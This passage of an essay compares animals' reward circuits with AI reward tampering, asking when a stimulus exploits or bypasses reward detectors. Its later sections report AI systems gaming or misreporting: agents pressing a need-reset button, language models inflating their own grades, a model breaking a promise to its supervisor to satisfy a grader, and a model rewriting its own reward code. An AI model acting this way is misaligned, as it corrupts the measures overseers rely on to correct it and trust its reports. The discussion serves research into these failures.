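Both answers are hard to defend. A fly doesn't help a frog if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby, so Millikan's signal might have to stand for uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan replies that the visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of indicating them. Neander's problem is that the frog's eye responds to an object only by responding to the light it reflects, so the signal might stand for the light instead. Neander replies that selection favoured the response to light because it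 was a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. Critics have found fault with both replies.

### The same question about sweetness

Applied to taste, Neander's reasoning suggests that the sweet receptor is for finding molecules that fit it, because the receptor can't measure energy. Millikan's suggests that it is for finding energy, because energy is what made eating sweet things useful. A narrower answer could be that it is for finding energy the eater needs. For each answer, the table shows which rewards supply what the receptor is for finding.

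| What sweet taste is for | Honey when hungry | Boiled sweets after a large dinner | Diet drink | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that fit the receptor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding energy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finding energy the eater needs | Yes | No | No | No |

The answers differ for the sweets and the diet drink, but electrical current fails on every row. The choice between Neander and Millikan therefore determines whether a diet drink misleads the drinker. On either account, the drink plainly acts through the tongue.

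Toads show the same thing. Starting in the 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert found that a weak current in the part of a toad's brain that receives signals from its eyes can make it snap at prey that isn't there. Unlike a pellet, the current bypasses the eye, and that difference doesn't depend on what the eye's detector is for.

Bergman thinks philosophers should stop looking for a single answer about the frog. They disagree about which answer a good theory should give, and Bergman argues that the best explanation is that no single answer exists, just as no exact height separates tall people from the rest. This argument isn't strong on its own, since people also disagree about questions that do have answers. But even if Bergman is right, the two-step test is little affected, because it would be undermined only if some reasonable account of what the circuit is for made electrical current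 count as exploiting, and none of the three above does.

### Why is a sweetener different from morphine?

The more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a detector. Sucralose activates one receptor in place of sugar, and morphine activates another in place of the body's own opioids. Both molecules come from outside the body and trigger the effects that normally follow, so it may seem arbitrary to say that sucralose exploits the causes of reward while morphine bypasses them.

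The body's opioids, like dopamine, carry signals between cells. Normally, an opioid receptor becomes active after something earlier in the chain of signals has responded to food, an injury or some other event. Morphine skips those earlier steps by activating the receptor itself, while sucralose starts the chain at its beginning.

Neander's reply about light supports this. The body's opioids are an intermediate link, as light is for the frog. Selection favoured a response to them because it was a means of responding to the events that led to their release, such as eating, and not the other way round.

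Cases involving hormones are less clear. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin. Cells in the stomach have already responded to its emptiness by the time ghrelin reaches the brain, so it seems better to treat the ghrelin receptor as a later link in the signal's path. An injection of ghrelin would then bypass the stomach. But one could also call the receptor a detector of hunger, since hunger is a condition of the body, and someone who studied only the dopamine cells might reasonably treat ghrelin as the input to those cells.

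Some substances alter the detector itself. Miraculin, a protein in a West African berry, has almost no taste, but it makes lemons taste sweet for an hour or so after someone eats the berry. Ayako Koizumi and colleagues reported in 2011 that miraculin binds to the sweet receptor and activates it when acid arrives. The lemon supplies nothing that the unaltered receptor responds to, yet everything downstream of the receptor works normally.

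The two-step test's scoring method doesn't clearly classify a lemon that tastes sweet because of miraculin. If one restores only the machinery downstream of the receptor, the lemon still tastes sweet and counts as exploiting. If one also restores the receptor, the sweetness disappears and the lemon counts as bypassing. The second choice seems better because miraculin, unlike sucralose, changes what the receptor responds to. But defining bypassing as action *downstream* of the detectors doesn't require that choice.

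Ordinary sucralose is easier to score, although it activates the tongue and not the gut. Suppose it gives a tongue reading of 9 and a gut reading of 0. An intact mechanism would also produce a total of 9, so none of the reward comes from bypassing, and the drink exploits the tongue's detector. Now add the light that researchers used to switch on cells deep in the brain while animals drank sucralose, and suppose it contributes the 6 units that sugar would have produced through the gut. The signal rises to 15, of which the light's 6 units, or 40%, come from bypassing the gut's detector, while the drink still exploits the tongue's.

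### Alcohol

Alcohol is a mixture of this kind in a single molecule. It provides about seven kilocalories per gram, has a taste, and acts on the brain.

Researchers have partly separated these routes. Yuri Blednov and colleagues found in 2008 that mice lacking parts of the machinery for sweet taste drank less alcohol than ordinary mice, so part of alcohol's appeal depends on taste. Gregory Gatto and colleagues reported in 1994 that rats bred to prefer alcohol would work for tiny amounts of it delivered directly into the brain region that contains the dopamine cells. Those rats neither tasted nor digested the alcohol, which is good evidence that part of its reward is a bypass.

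How much each route contributes to alcohol's reward depends on the drink and the drinker. A sweet liqueur provides more taste reward than vodka, and the calories should matter more to a hungry person. The routes may also strengthen or weaken one another, in which case no single percentage would describe alcohol in general.

The history of our attraction to alcohol is uncertain too. The biologist Robert Dudley proposed in 2000 that our ancestors used the smell of alcohol to find ripe fruit. If so, the smell is a proxy cue, and a drink that attracts us by its smell exploits a detector in the nose. That alone wouldn't make alcohol's action on the dopamine cells less of a bypass, because a primate could follow the smell to the fruit without that action.

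### Caffeine in nectar

Some flowers drug the animals that visit them. In 2013, Geraldine Wright and colleagues found caffeine in the nectar of coffee and citrus plants, usually at levels too low to put bees off with a bitter taste. They trained honeybees to associate a scent with sugar water. After 24 hours, bees whose sugar water had contained caffeine were three times as likely to remember the scent as bees that had received sugar alone. The caffeine made cells in the mushroom body, the bees' learning centre, respond more strongly.

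The sugar in the nectar is real and reaches the bee through its taste cells, so that part is straightforward. Caffeine is harder to place because it acts so late in the chain. It seems to change how much the bee learns from a reward, and may not raise the reward signal at all. In the learning rule used earlier, this would be like increasing the learning rate α while leaving the reward λ alone:

| Rewards received | Prediction with α = 0.5 | Prediction with α = 0.8 |
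|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 9.92 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 10 |

With a reward worth 10 units, the second bee has learned much more of the flower's value after one visit, but both bees eventually value it correctly. This is only an analogy, because the experiment measured memory a day later, not the speed of learning. The case doesn't meet the definition of bypassing because the reward signal doesn't rise, but an early habit would still be stronger than the intact mechanism would have made it. A test based only on the reward signal would not detect this interference.

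Caffeine may also make nectar seem better than it is. In 2015 Margaret Couvillon and colleagues offered bees sugar water with and without caffeine, and the bees given caffeine visited more often and danced more to recruit others. According to a model, the colony could store less honey as a result. If caffeine also makes bees overvalue nectar, it is a partial bypass that evolved because it benefits the plant.

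### Catnip

Cats rub their faces and roll on catnip and on silver vine, an Asian plant with a similar effect. This looks like intoxication. Reiko Uenoyama and colleagues reported in 2021 that exposure to the active compound in silver vine raised cats' levels of one of the body's own opioids, and that a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced their rubbing. But the rubbing also transferred the compound to the cats' fur, and fewer mosquitoes then landed on them.

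If selection favoured the response because it protected cats from mosquitoes, the reward is doing what it evolved to do. The experiment doesn't prove that selection favoured it for this reason, because a behaviour can have a useful effect today without having evolved for it. Wild relatives of the cat, including leopards and jaguars, also respond to the compound, so the response is probably old, but that is consistent with other explanations too.

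Catnip exploits a detector rather than bypassing the signal, whether or not the mosquito explanation is right. Benjamin Hart and Mitzi Leedy showed in 1985 that cats need their sense of smell to respond to catnip. A response in the cat's nose triggers the release of its own opioids, which reward it. If the mosquito explanation is wrong, catnip is an odd smell that happens to trigger a strong response. Morphine acts on the same family of receptors without a sensory response coming first.

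### When an animal evolved to seek the drug

Evolutionary history matters more when a substance acts inside the body and selection may have favoured seeking it. Some wasps lay their eggs in fruit fly larvae, and Neil Milan, Balint Kacsoh and Todd Schlenke found in 2012 that infected larvae move towards food that contains more alcohol. The alcohol often kills the wasps growing inside them. If these larvae evolved to find alcohol rewarding when infected, then responding to alcohol is one of their reward circuit's functions. Part of the machinery that alcohol acts on might even be an alcohol detector.

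The neurotoxin regulation hypothesis would do the same for nicotine in people, but it would cover only the substances and doses that our ancestors regularly took. It wouldn't cover injected heroin, and certainly not electrical current from an electrode.

On present evidence, tobacco still counts as a bypass. Stronger evidence for the hypothesis might come from comparing species, as it did for sweet taste. Until then, the classification of nicotine is less certain than that of electrodes, even though researchers know in detail where nicotine acts.

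### Armstrong's barometers

AI researchers have a test that needs no evolutionary history. They ask whether a machine interferes with the measurement of its success, and they call such interference wireheading, after the idea of a person with a wire in the brain's reward circuit. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply the term to agents that manipulate the measurement process instead of doing the task.

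In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI seems to behave well, and the AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the button was meant to measure good behaviour, this is wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector and the AI's owners only want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software behaving in the same way has done what they wanted.

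Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* later gave a more exact definition. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and has the task of raising air pressure. It is wireheading if it resets the world's barometers to show high pressure, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it fails its makers badly but isn't wireheading, because it has changed the atmosphere itself.

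If the domes grew until they merged into one that covered the Earth, that dome would raise the pressure of all the air people breathe, and Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading. The answer changes as the domes grow, but at no obvious point. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the middle cases may never arise. That could be true of a perfect planner, but if someone did build a medium-sized dome, we would still have to decide whether it counts as wireheading.

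By the two-step test, the size of the dome doesn't matter, because the air inside even the smallest dome really is at high pressure and the barometer responds to it correctly. Every dome exploits the causes of the reading, while resetting the barometers bypasses them. The two tests therefore divide Armstrong's examples in different places. A diet drink acts on the tongue roughly as a small dome acts on a barometer, so if the goal of tasting is to get energy, the drink is wireheading by Armstrong's definition, even though it exploits an intact detector.

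This makes Armstrong's test better at capturing what is disappointing about the diet drink, but worse at separating the drink from cocaine, since both count as wireheading. The test also requires judgement about how narrow a channel is. Armstrong considers an AI that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by circling endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the game contains little besides steering and hitting targets. The same circling in a corner of *SimCity*, where the score is supposed to reflect how well the player runs a whole city, would be closer to wireheading.

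Animals raise the further problem of whose goal to use. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier essay pointed out that a person who takes heroin may be getting what they want, and is wireheading only from the standpoint of evolution. Armstrong mostly agreed but added that people with addictions sometimes don't want the drug, and can do things they didn't want to do before, during or after. Morphine after surgery is a clearer case. The patient and the surgeon both want pain relief, so relative to their goal nothing has gone wrong, despite the bypass.

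### Causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues ask which route an action takes to the reward. In their diagrams, arrows connect each event to the events it can influence. For the program that pushes diamonds, three routes matter:

- action → diamonds in the goal area → reward
- action → reward rule → reward
- action → link between the diamonds and what the camera shows → camera picture → reward

The designer wants the program to use the first route. The second is tampering with the reward function, and the third is tampering with its input. If a diagram contains no path from an action through the reward function to the reward, the program can gain nothing by changing the function. If there is such a path, tampering may increase the reward, but the diagram alone can't show that it does.

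The definition of each kind of tampering depends on what the designer intended. A program tampers with its reward function if it breaks one of the conditions under which the designer expected the function to be correct. It tampers with its input if it changes the relation between the input and the task-relevant facts more than the designer meant to allow. For example, a robot can change its camera's input by turning its head without tampering, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens counts as tampering.

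The usual mathematical description of a learning problem lists the possible situations, the moves that lead from one to another and the reward in each. Everitt and colleagues point out that, under these definitions, nobody can identify tampering from such a list alone. In one of their grids, stepping on certain tiles changes whether rocks or diamonds earn points. Unless a label marks those tiles as part of the reward function, nobody can tell whether stepping on them is tampering or an ordinary way to score.

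Everitt and colleagues class electrodes and drugs as tampering with the reward function, and virtual reality as tampering with the input, because it fools our senses and makes our surroundings seem more interesting than they are. Applying this distinction to a brain requires deciding where the input ends and the reward function begins. An electrode often excites fibres on their way to the dopamine cells. The current tampers with the reward function if the function includes those fibres, but feeds it false input if the function begins at the dopamine cells. Cocaine is easier to classify because it acts later in the pathway.

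Applied to some of the cases above, the three tests give these results:

| Case | Selected-effect test | Armstrong's test | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiled sweets after a large dinner | Exploiting | Not wireheading, if the goal is energy | Gaming |
| Diet drink | Exploiting | Wireheading, if the goal is energy | Input tampering |
| Small dome around each barometer | Exploiting | Wireheading | Input tampering |
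| One dome around the Earth | Exploiting | Not wireheading | No tampering |
| Resetting the barometers | Bypassing | Wireheading | Input tampering |
| Cocaine | Bypassing | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering |

Armstrong's test requires a goal and a rough idea of how large the measuring channel is compared with that goal. The goal can be anyone's, so the verdict depends on who sets it. Everitt and colleagues' test requires a causal diagram, a decision about which part of it is the reward function, and the intentions of a designer or user. Relying on intentions is reasonable for a program, because its designer can often say what conditions were intended. Evolution has no intentions, so for an animal one has to use the conditions under which its circuit evolved.

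Once that replacement is made, the causal analysis comes close to the two-step test, which also depends on the route the signal took. They still differ over false input. Everitt and colleagues put a fake diamond in front of the camera in the same category as a fault in the camera's wiring, while the two-step test treats the first as exploiting and the second as bypassing. The broader category is more useful for deciding whether to trust a reading. The two-step test is better for locating the interference, and it has an advantage for animals because it doesn't require anyone to have wanted anything.

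### Is the boundary sharp?

For electrical current and cocaine, the boundary is about as sharp as biology allows, because their classification is the same on every plausible account of what the circuit is for. Alcohol falls on both sides, since it partly exploits the causes of reward and partly bypasses the signal. How much of its reward comes from each route is a matter of degree, but each route can still be classified on its own.

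The verdict can also depend on which stage of the chain one examines. Papineau argues that states simpler than beliefs and desires have content only relative to a system, so the same state can stand for different things in different systems. Detectors seem to work the same way. Sucralose is one of the things the sweet receptor responds to, but for someone studying how the body obtains energy, the tongue is only an early stage, and sucralose produces a signal of energy without supplying any. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that something bypasses the causes of reward should name the detectors it bypasses.

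### Is the category worth having?

Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, was sceptical of Armstrong's definition in 2019. Shah regarded wireheading as a fuzzy part of the larger problem of AI systems that satisfy the letter of a goal but miss its point. Shah doubted that anyone would solve all wireheading without also solving the larger problem, because wireheading has no distinguishing features that a solution could use. Shah also thought it likely that other kinds of failure could end in catastrophe.

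A commenter on Armstrong's essay asked much the same question, reasoning that the remedy is always to find a reward that matches the real goal. Another replied that different failures might need different remedies.

The work of Everitt and colleagues suggests that this is right, at least for narrower categories. One of their remedies is to have a program evaluate its plans using its current reward rule, so that it gains no points by planning to rewrite the rule. This doesn't help against a picture taped to the lens, because the current rule would count the picture as a diamond. For that problem, they consider basing the reward on the program's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of on what its camera shows at that moment. They acknowledge that neither remedy helps if the rule rewards the wrong thing.

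Shah had allowed for this, naming reward tampering as a kind of wireheading with features clear enough that it could have its own solution. The objection is therefore strong against a category as broad as Armstrong's, which includes false input, altered machinery and threats against the people who give the reward. It is weaker against bypassing, which is narrower because it depends on where something enters the chain.

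## Do artificial learners exploit and bypass their rewards in the same graded way?

Programs and animals can act on the chain behind their reward signals at similar points:

| Where the learner acts | Animal | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewarded event in the world | Eats sweets after a large dinner | Drops a key and picks it up again for more reward | Exploiting |
| What reaches the sensor | Has a diet drink | Holds a fake diamond up to its camera | Exploiting |
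| Between the sensor and the reward rule | Presses a lever for current | Resets a stored value that the rule reads | Bypassing |
| The reward itself | Takes cocaine | Overwrites the reward number | Bypassing |

### Three needs and a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested two of these routes in one system. Each agent had 640 moves to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square on a small grid. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, and slower agents earned less.

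The agent also had three needs, loosely modelled on drives like hunger: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every move, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowered the first need slightly, while picking up the key or moving the door could bring the matching need down to zero. The reward depended on the total drive:

drive = (explore need)² + (grasp need)² + (open need)²

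reward from needs = drive before the move − drive after the move

An agent's total reward here can't exceed the drive it starts with. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so an agent that brings every need to zero at once earns 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/40 per move, after 40 idle moves each need is at 1, the drive is 3, and the agent has lost 3 points. Bringing the needs back to zero earns back those 3 points, which returns the total to 0.75. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this one as safer, because an agent has little to gain from extreme behaviour.

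In some runs, Metoyer turned one of the game's seven actions, which normally does nothing, into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it is a bypass because the needs fall without the agent seeing, picking up or opening anything. A press would earn no relief if the needs could fall only through the detectors. Dropping the key and picking it up again is exploiting because the detector responds to a real pick-up.

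### Satisfied agents that didn't solve the task

The agent learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and fetch a ball, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

The agents failed because they could satisfy their needs themselves, not because they had needs. In one setting, agents with no needs solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs but no reset solved it in all 20. When agents could satisfy the needs themselves, they solved it in only 1 of 20 runs, so having the signal was then worse than having none.

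The agents would have received more reward from completing the task than from pressing the button, so a larger reward doesn't explain why they pressed it. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that the best plans were to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, for a total of at least 1.46 points. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7, less than half of the reward available to them.

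They also still moved almost at random. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that this is the underlying cause of the failure. An agent choosing at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 moves, which probably keeps its needs low and earns it most of the capped reward. These frequent small rewards may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal by chance at some point. Of those, 77 later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the way.

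All 20 runs solved the task when each press carried a penalty of 0.1 points, compared with 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01. Even at the higher penalty, 7 of the agents still pressed at least once per attempt on average. Metoyer had predicted 3 successes at that penalty, one of 9 wrong predictions out of 23 registered in advance.

### Farming the key

Some agents without a reset button farmed the key instead, picking it up again and again. More agents did this when their needs grew faster. None farmed at growth rates of 1/160 per move or slower, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

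At the fastest rate, the farmers kept their need to pick things up low, but their other two needs stayed near their maximum and they ended each attempt with a loss of more than a point. They repeated a behavior that brought immediate relief, although they could have used the same moves to reach the goal.

When a separate group of agents was rewarded only for the first time they picked up the key in each attempt, none of them farmed and all 20 solved the task. This suggests that farmers picked up the key repeatedly because repeats were rewarded. But farming was less general than tampering. It didn't persist in the second task, and it disappeared in the first when Metoyer turned off a common setting that rescales each batch of learning signals to a standard size.

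### Did training select the pressing?

On Garson's account, a learned behaviour has a function if the learner keeps doing it because of what it brought about. An agent that presses at random doesn't meet this condition, even if each press brings relief. With seven actions, a random agent would press 14.3% of the time. The trained agents pressed this often:

| Growth of needs per move | Rescaling | Button resets needs | Button does nothing |
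|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 (slow) | On | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160 (slow) | Off | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40 (fast) | On | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40 (fast) | Off | 18.9% | 1.9% |

When needs grew fast, the agents pressed a working button more often than chance and almost never pressed a useless one. Part of this gap could be because agents with a useless button had mostly learned the task, and an agent heading straight for the goal makes few unnecessary moves. But even the 9 agents in the third row that farmed the key instead of solving the task pressed the useless button no more than 1.3% of the time. Training therefore seems to have favored pressing because of its effect on the needs.

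When needs grew slowly, training made agents press the button less often than chance. With rescaling off, agents pressed a working button barely more than a useless one. With rescaling on, the gap was larger, but every agent with the useless button had solved the task. These results make it doubtful that training selected pressing for its effect on reward.

The average rate could still hide some learning. A press gives more reward if the needs have had time to grow since the last one. With rescaling on, presses came about 16 moves apart at slow growth and about 4 apart at fast growth, so each need had reached roughly 0.1 by the next press in both cases, as one would expect if the agents had learned how often pressing was worthwhile. At slow growth, pressing also rose to 25% early in training before it fell. Disconnecting the button after training could settle the matter by showing whether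 the pressing fades, as it did when Olds switched off his rats' current.

Each press bypasses the detectors, whatever the reason for it. But the two-step test classifies a behaviour by how a reward strengthened it, and when growth is slow, there may be no such behaviour.

### A drug for a snake

In an earlier experiment, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to give artificial agents something like a drug. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts from Redish's model, in which a drug causes a prediction error that learning can't cancel. The agents played Snake, a game in which a snake grows by eating seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Beside each ordinary seed was a "drug" that gave a larger immediate reward but made the snake grow faster, which made it harder to steer.

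In one version, the drug gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and added four cells to the snake. In another, it gave six times the reward and added eight cells. Agents in both versions scored lower than agents for which the drug did nothing, and they ate slightly more drugs than seeds. This is weak evidence of addiction, because the difference between drugs and seeds was not significant, and a snake that grows by eight cells at a time will crash sooner whether or not it prefers the drug.

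Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that should guarantee addiction:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

Here k is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's, γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later (0.9), n is the width of the grid (8) and L is the snake's starting length (4). They chose the stronger drug to meet this condition, but it doesn't, because the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. One drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds to meet it. Agents could still become addicted to a drug that doesn't meet the condition, but the experiment didn't test the formula.

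The "drug" in this game was more like a rich food with a delayed penalty than like cocaine. The game's rules rewarded the agent for eating it, so the agent didn't bypass its reward signal by doing so. Behzadan and colleagues also left out the extra dopamine term from Redish's model, so an agent could learn to predict the drug's reward exactly.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Some models received an outside score as their reward. Others also graded their own answers and received either that grade or the outside score as their reward.

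When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, from 0 to 1, it gets the most reward by always giving itself a 1, even for imperfect work. In Metoyer's task, by contrast, the best plan still solved the problem.

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the outside score was about 0.05. When the outside score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the outside score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grades counted toward the reward and 0.55 when they didn't.

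The ignored grades serve as a control, like Metoyer's useless button. Since the prompts were identical, the extra 0.37 comes from rewarding models for their grades. The other 0.55 may be overconfidence, or partly a difference in scale. The outside score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few of them.

The inflated share of the reward varies, as with the different routes by which alcohol acts. Mistral still got 75% of the sums right while inflating its grades, so at most 0.25 points of its reward per sum were unearned. For Llama's summaries, about 0.90 of the 0.95 reward was unearned.

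It is less obvious where in the chain the inflation happens, because the model is both the learner and the detector. The reward is still computed correctly from the grade, but training has changed how the model grades, much as miraculin changes what the sweet receptor responds to. If the model from before training graded the same answers, much of the extra reward would presumably disappear. By that comparison, inflated grades bypass the quality of the answer, although nothing after the grading step has changed.

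These results come from small models and simple tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar behaviour in four games with built-in loopholes, including one for reward tampering and one for self-evaluation. Language models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A trait can become more common during training without helping to raise the reward. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the same point about evolution with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them because they are small.

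Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a formula from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, also describes how traits spread in a language model. For a trait that one can read off the answers themselves:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. Of these, 75% are correct, compared with 25% of the rest. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 55%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. This increase of five percentage points is the covariance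 of s and ω.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice sums with hints of varying accuracy. When 10% or 25% of the hints were right, the model ended up ignoring them. When 75% or 90% were right, two of three runs at each level ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones. The formula's estimate of the change was within 0.016 of the measured change.

They call any trait that spreads in this way without being an explicit target of the reward a hitchhiker. But following hints that are usually right leads to correct answers, so training selected hint-following for its effect on reward, even though the reward rule didn't mention hints. In a simpler simulation of theirs, the trait tended to occur in good answers but had no effect on the reward, like the green colour of Sober's balls. The covariance can be positive in both cases, so telling them apart requires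 an experiment that changes what the trait does, as Metoyer's did by disconnecting the button.

### Habits and models of the grader

Metoyer's agents could observe their needs, but they could press the button without representing how those needs turned into reward. A language model may have a representation of the grader and act on its prediction of what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from behaviour that reliably earns reward without any representation of the reward process.

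When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of each model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and a second copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding problem that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

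They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about its grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

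The increase may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it during a training course but did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Even in o3, the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

The method suggests how to distinguish tampering that training selected from tampering that a model chooses. An agent that presses a button out of habit should keep pressing until it experiences a change in reward. A model that tampers because of what it believes about its grader should stop once it believes that tampering no longer increases its reward, even if it has never experienced the change.

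This difference is independent of the one between exploiting and bypassing. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task is exploiting its reward, because it delivers exactly what the grader supposedly rewards.

| | Habit that training selected | Choice based on a model of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | Picking up the key repeatedly | Breaking a promise because the grader rewards finished tasks |
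| Bypassing | Pressing the reset when needs grow fast | Editing the code that calculates the reward |

Carson Denison and colleagues reported an example of the last kind in 2024. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to its own reward code. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although training had never rewarded it for doing that. In one case it reasoned that its reward came from a particular file, which it could edit. Training can't have selected this act for its past effects, because the act had none, but training had selected a more general tendency to look for ways around a task.

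More varied training may favour such general tendencies. If a trick works in only one of 100 training tasks, only that task strengthens it, whereas all 100 can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that with enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

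### Who decides what a reward is for?

The comparison with animals fails at the first step of the test, because natural selection determined what a monkey's reward circuit is for, whereas a designer's intention determines what most programs' rewards are for. The exceptions are programs whose reward rule was itself found by a search, as in Singh's simulations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) contrasts a language model with a dog that learns to sit for a treat. The dog already has a stake in the treat, while the model's only stake during training is the one its developer gives it.

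The reward a designer writes can also differ from the one they intended. Africa and Ting distinguish the intended reward, which is the quality of the answer, from the implemented reward, which is the model's own grade. The two differ before training starts. An animal's reward circuit can also respond to the wrong things, but it evolved by natural selection, which has no intended reward.

Designers can anticipate problems, which natural selection can't, and they can respond quickly, as Metoyer did by adding a penalty for using the reset button. But animals keep learning from their rewards throughout life, whereas a language model normally receives no reward after its release, so a habit from training can persist without reinforcement.

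Whether a program exploits or bypasses its reward can also depend on what its designer intended, as with Armstrong's government inspector. If Metoyer had intended the reset button as a way for agents to rest, pressing it would count as exploiting. An experimenter's intentions can't change how we classify a rat's lever pressing, because they don't change the history of the rat's ancestors.
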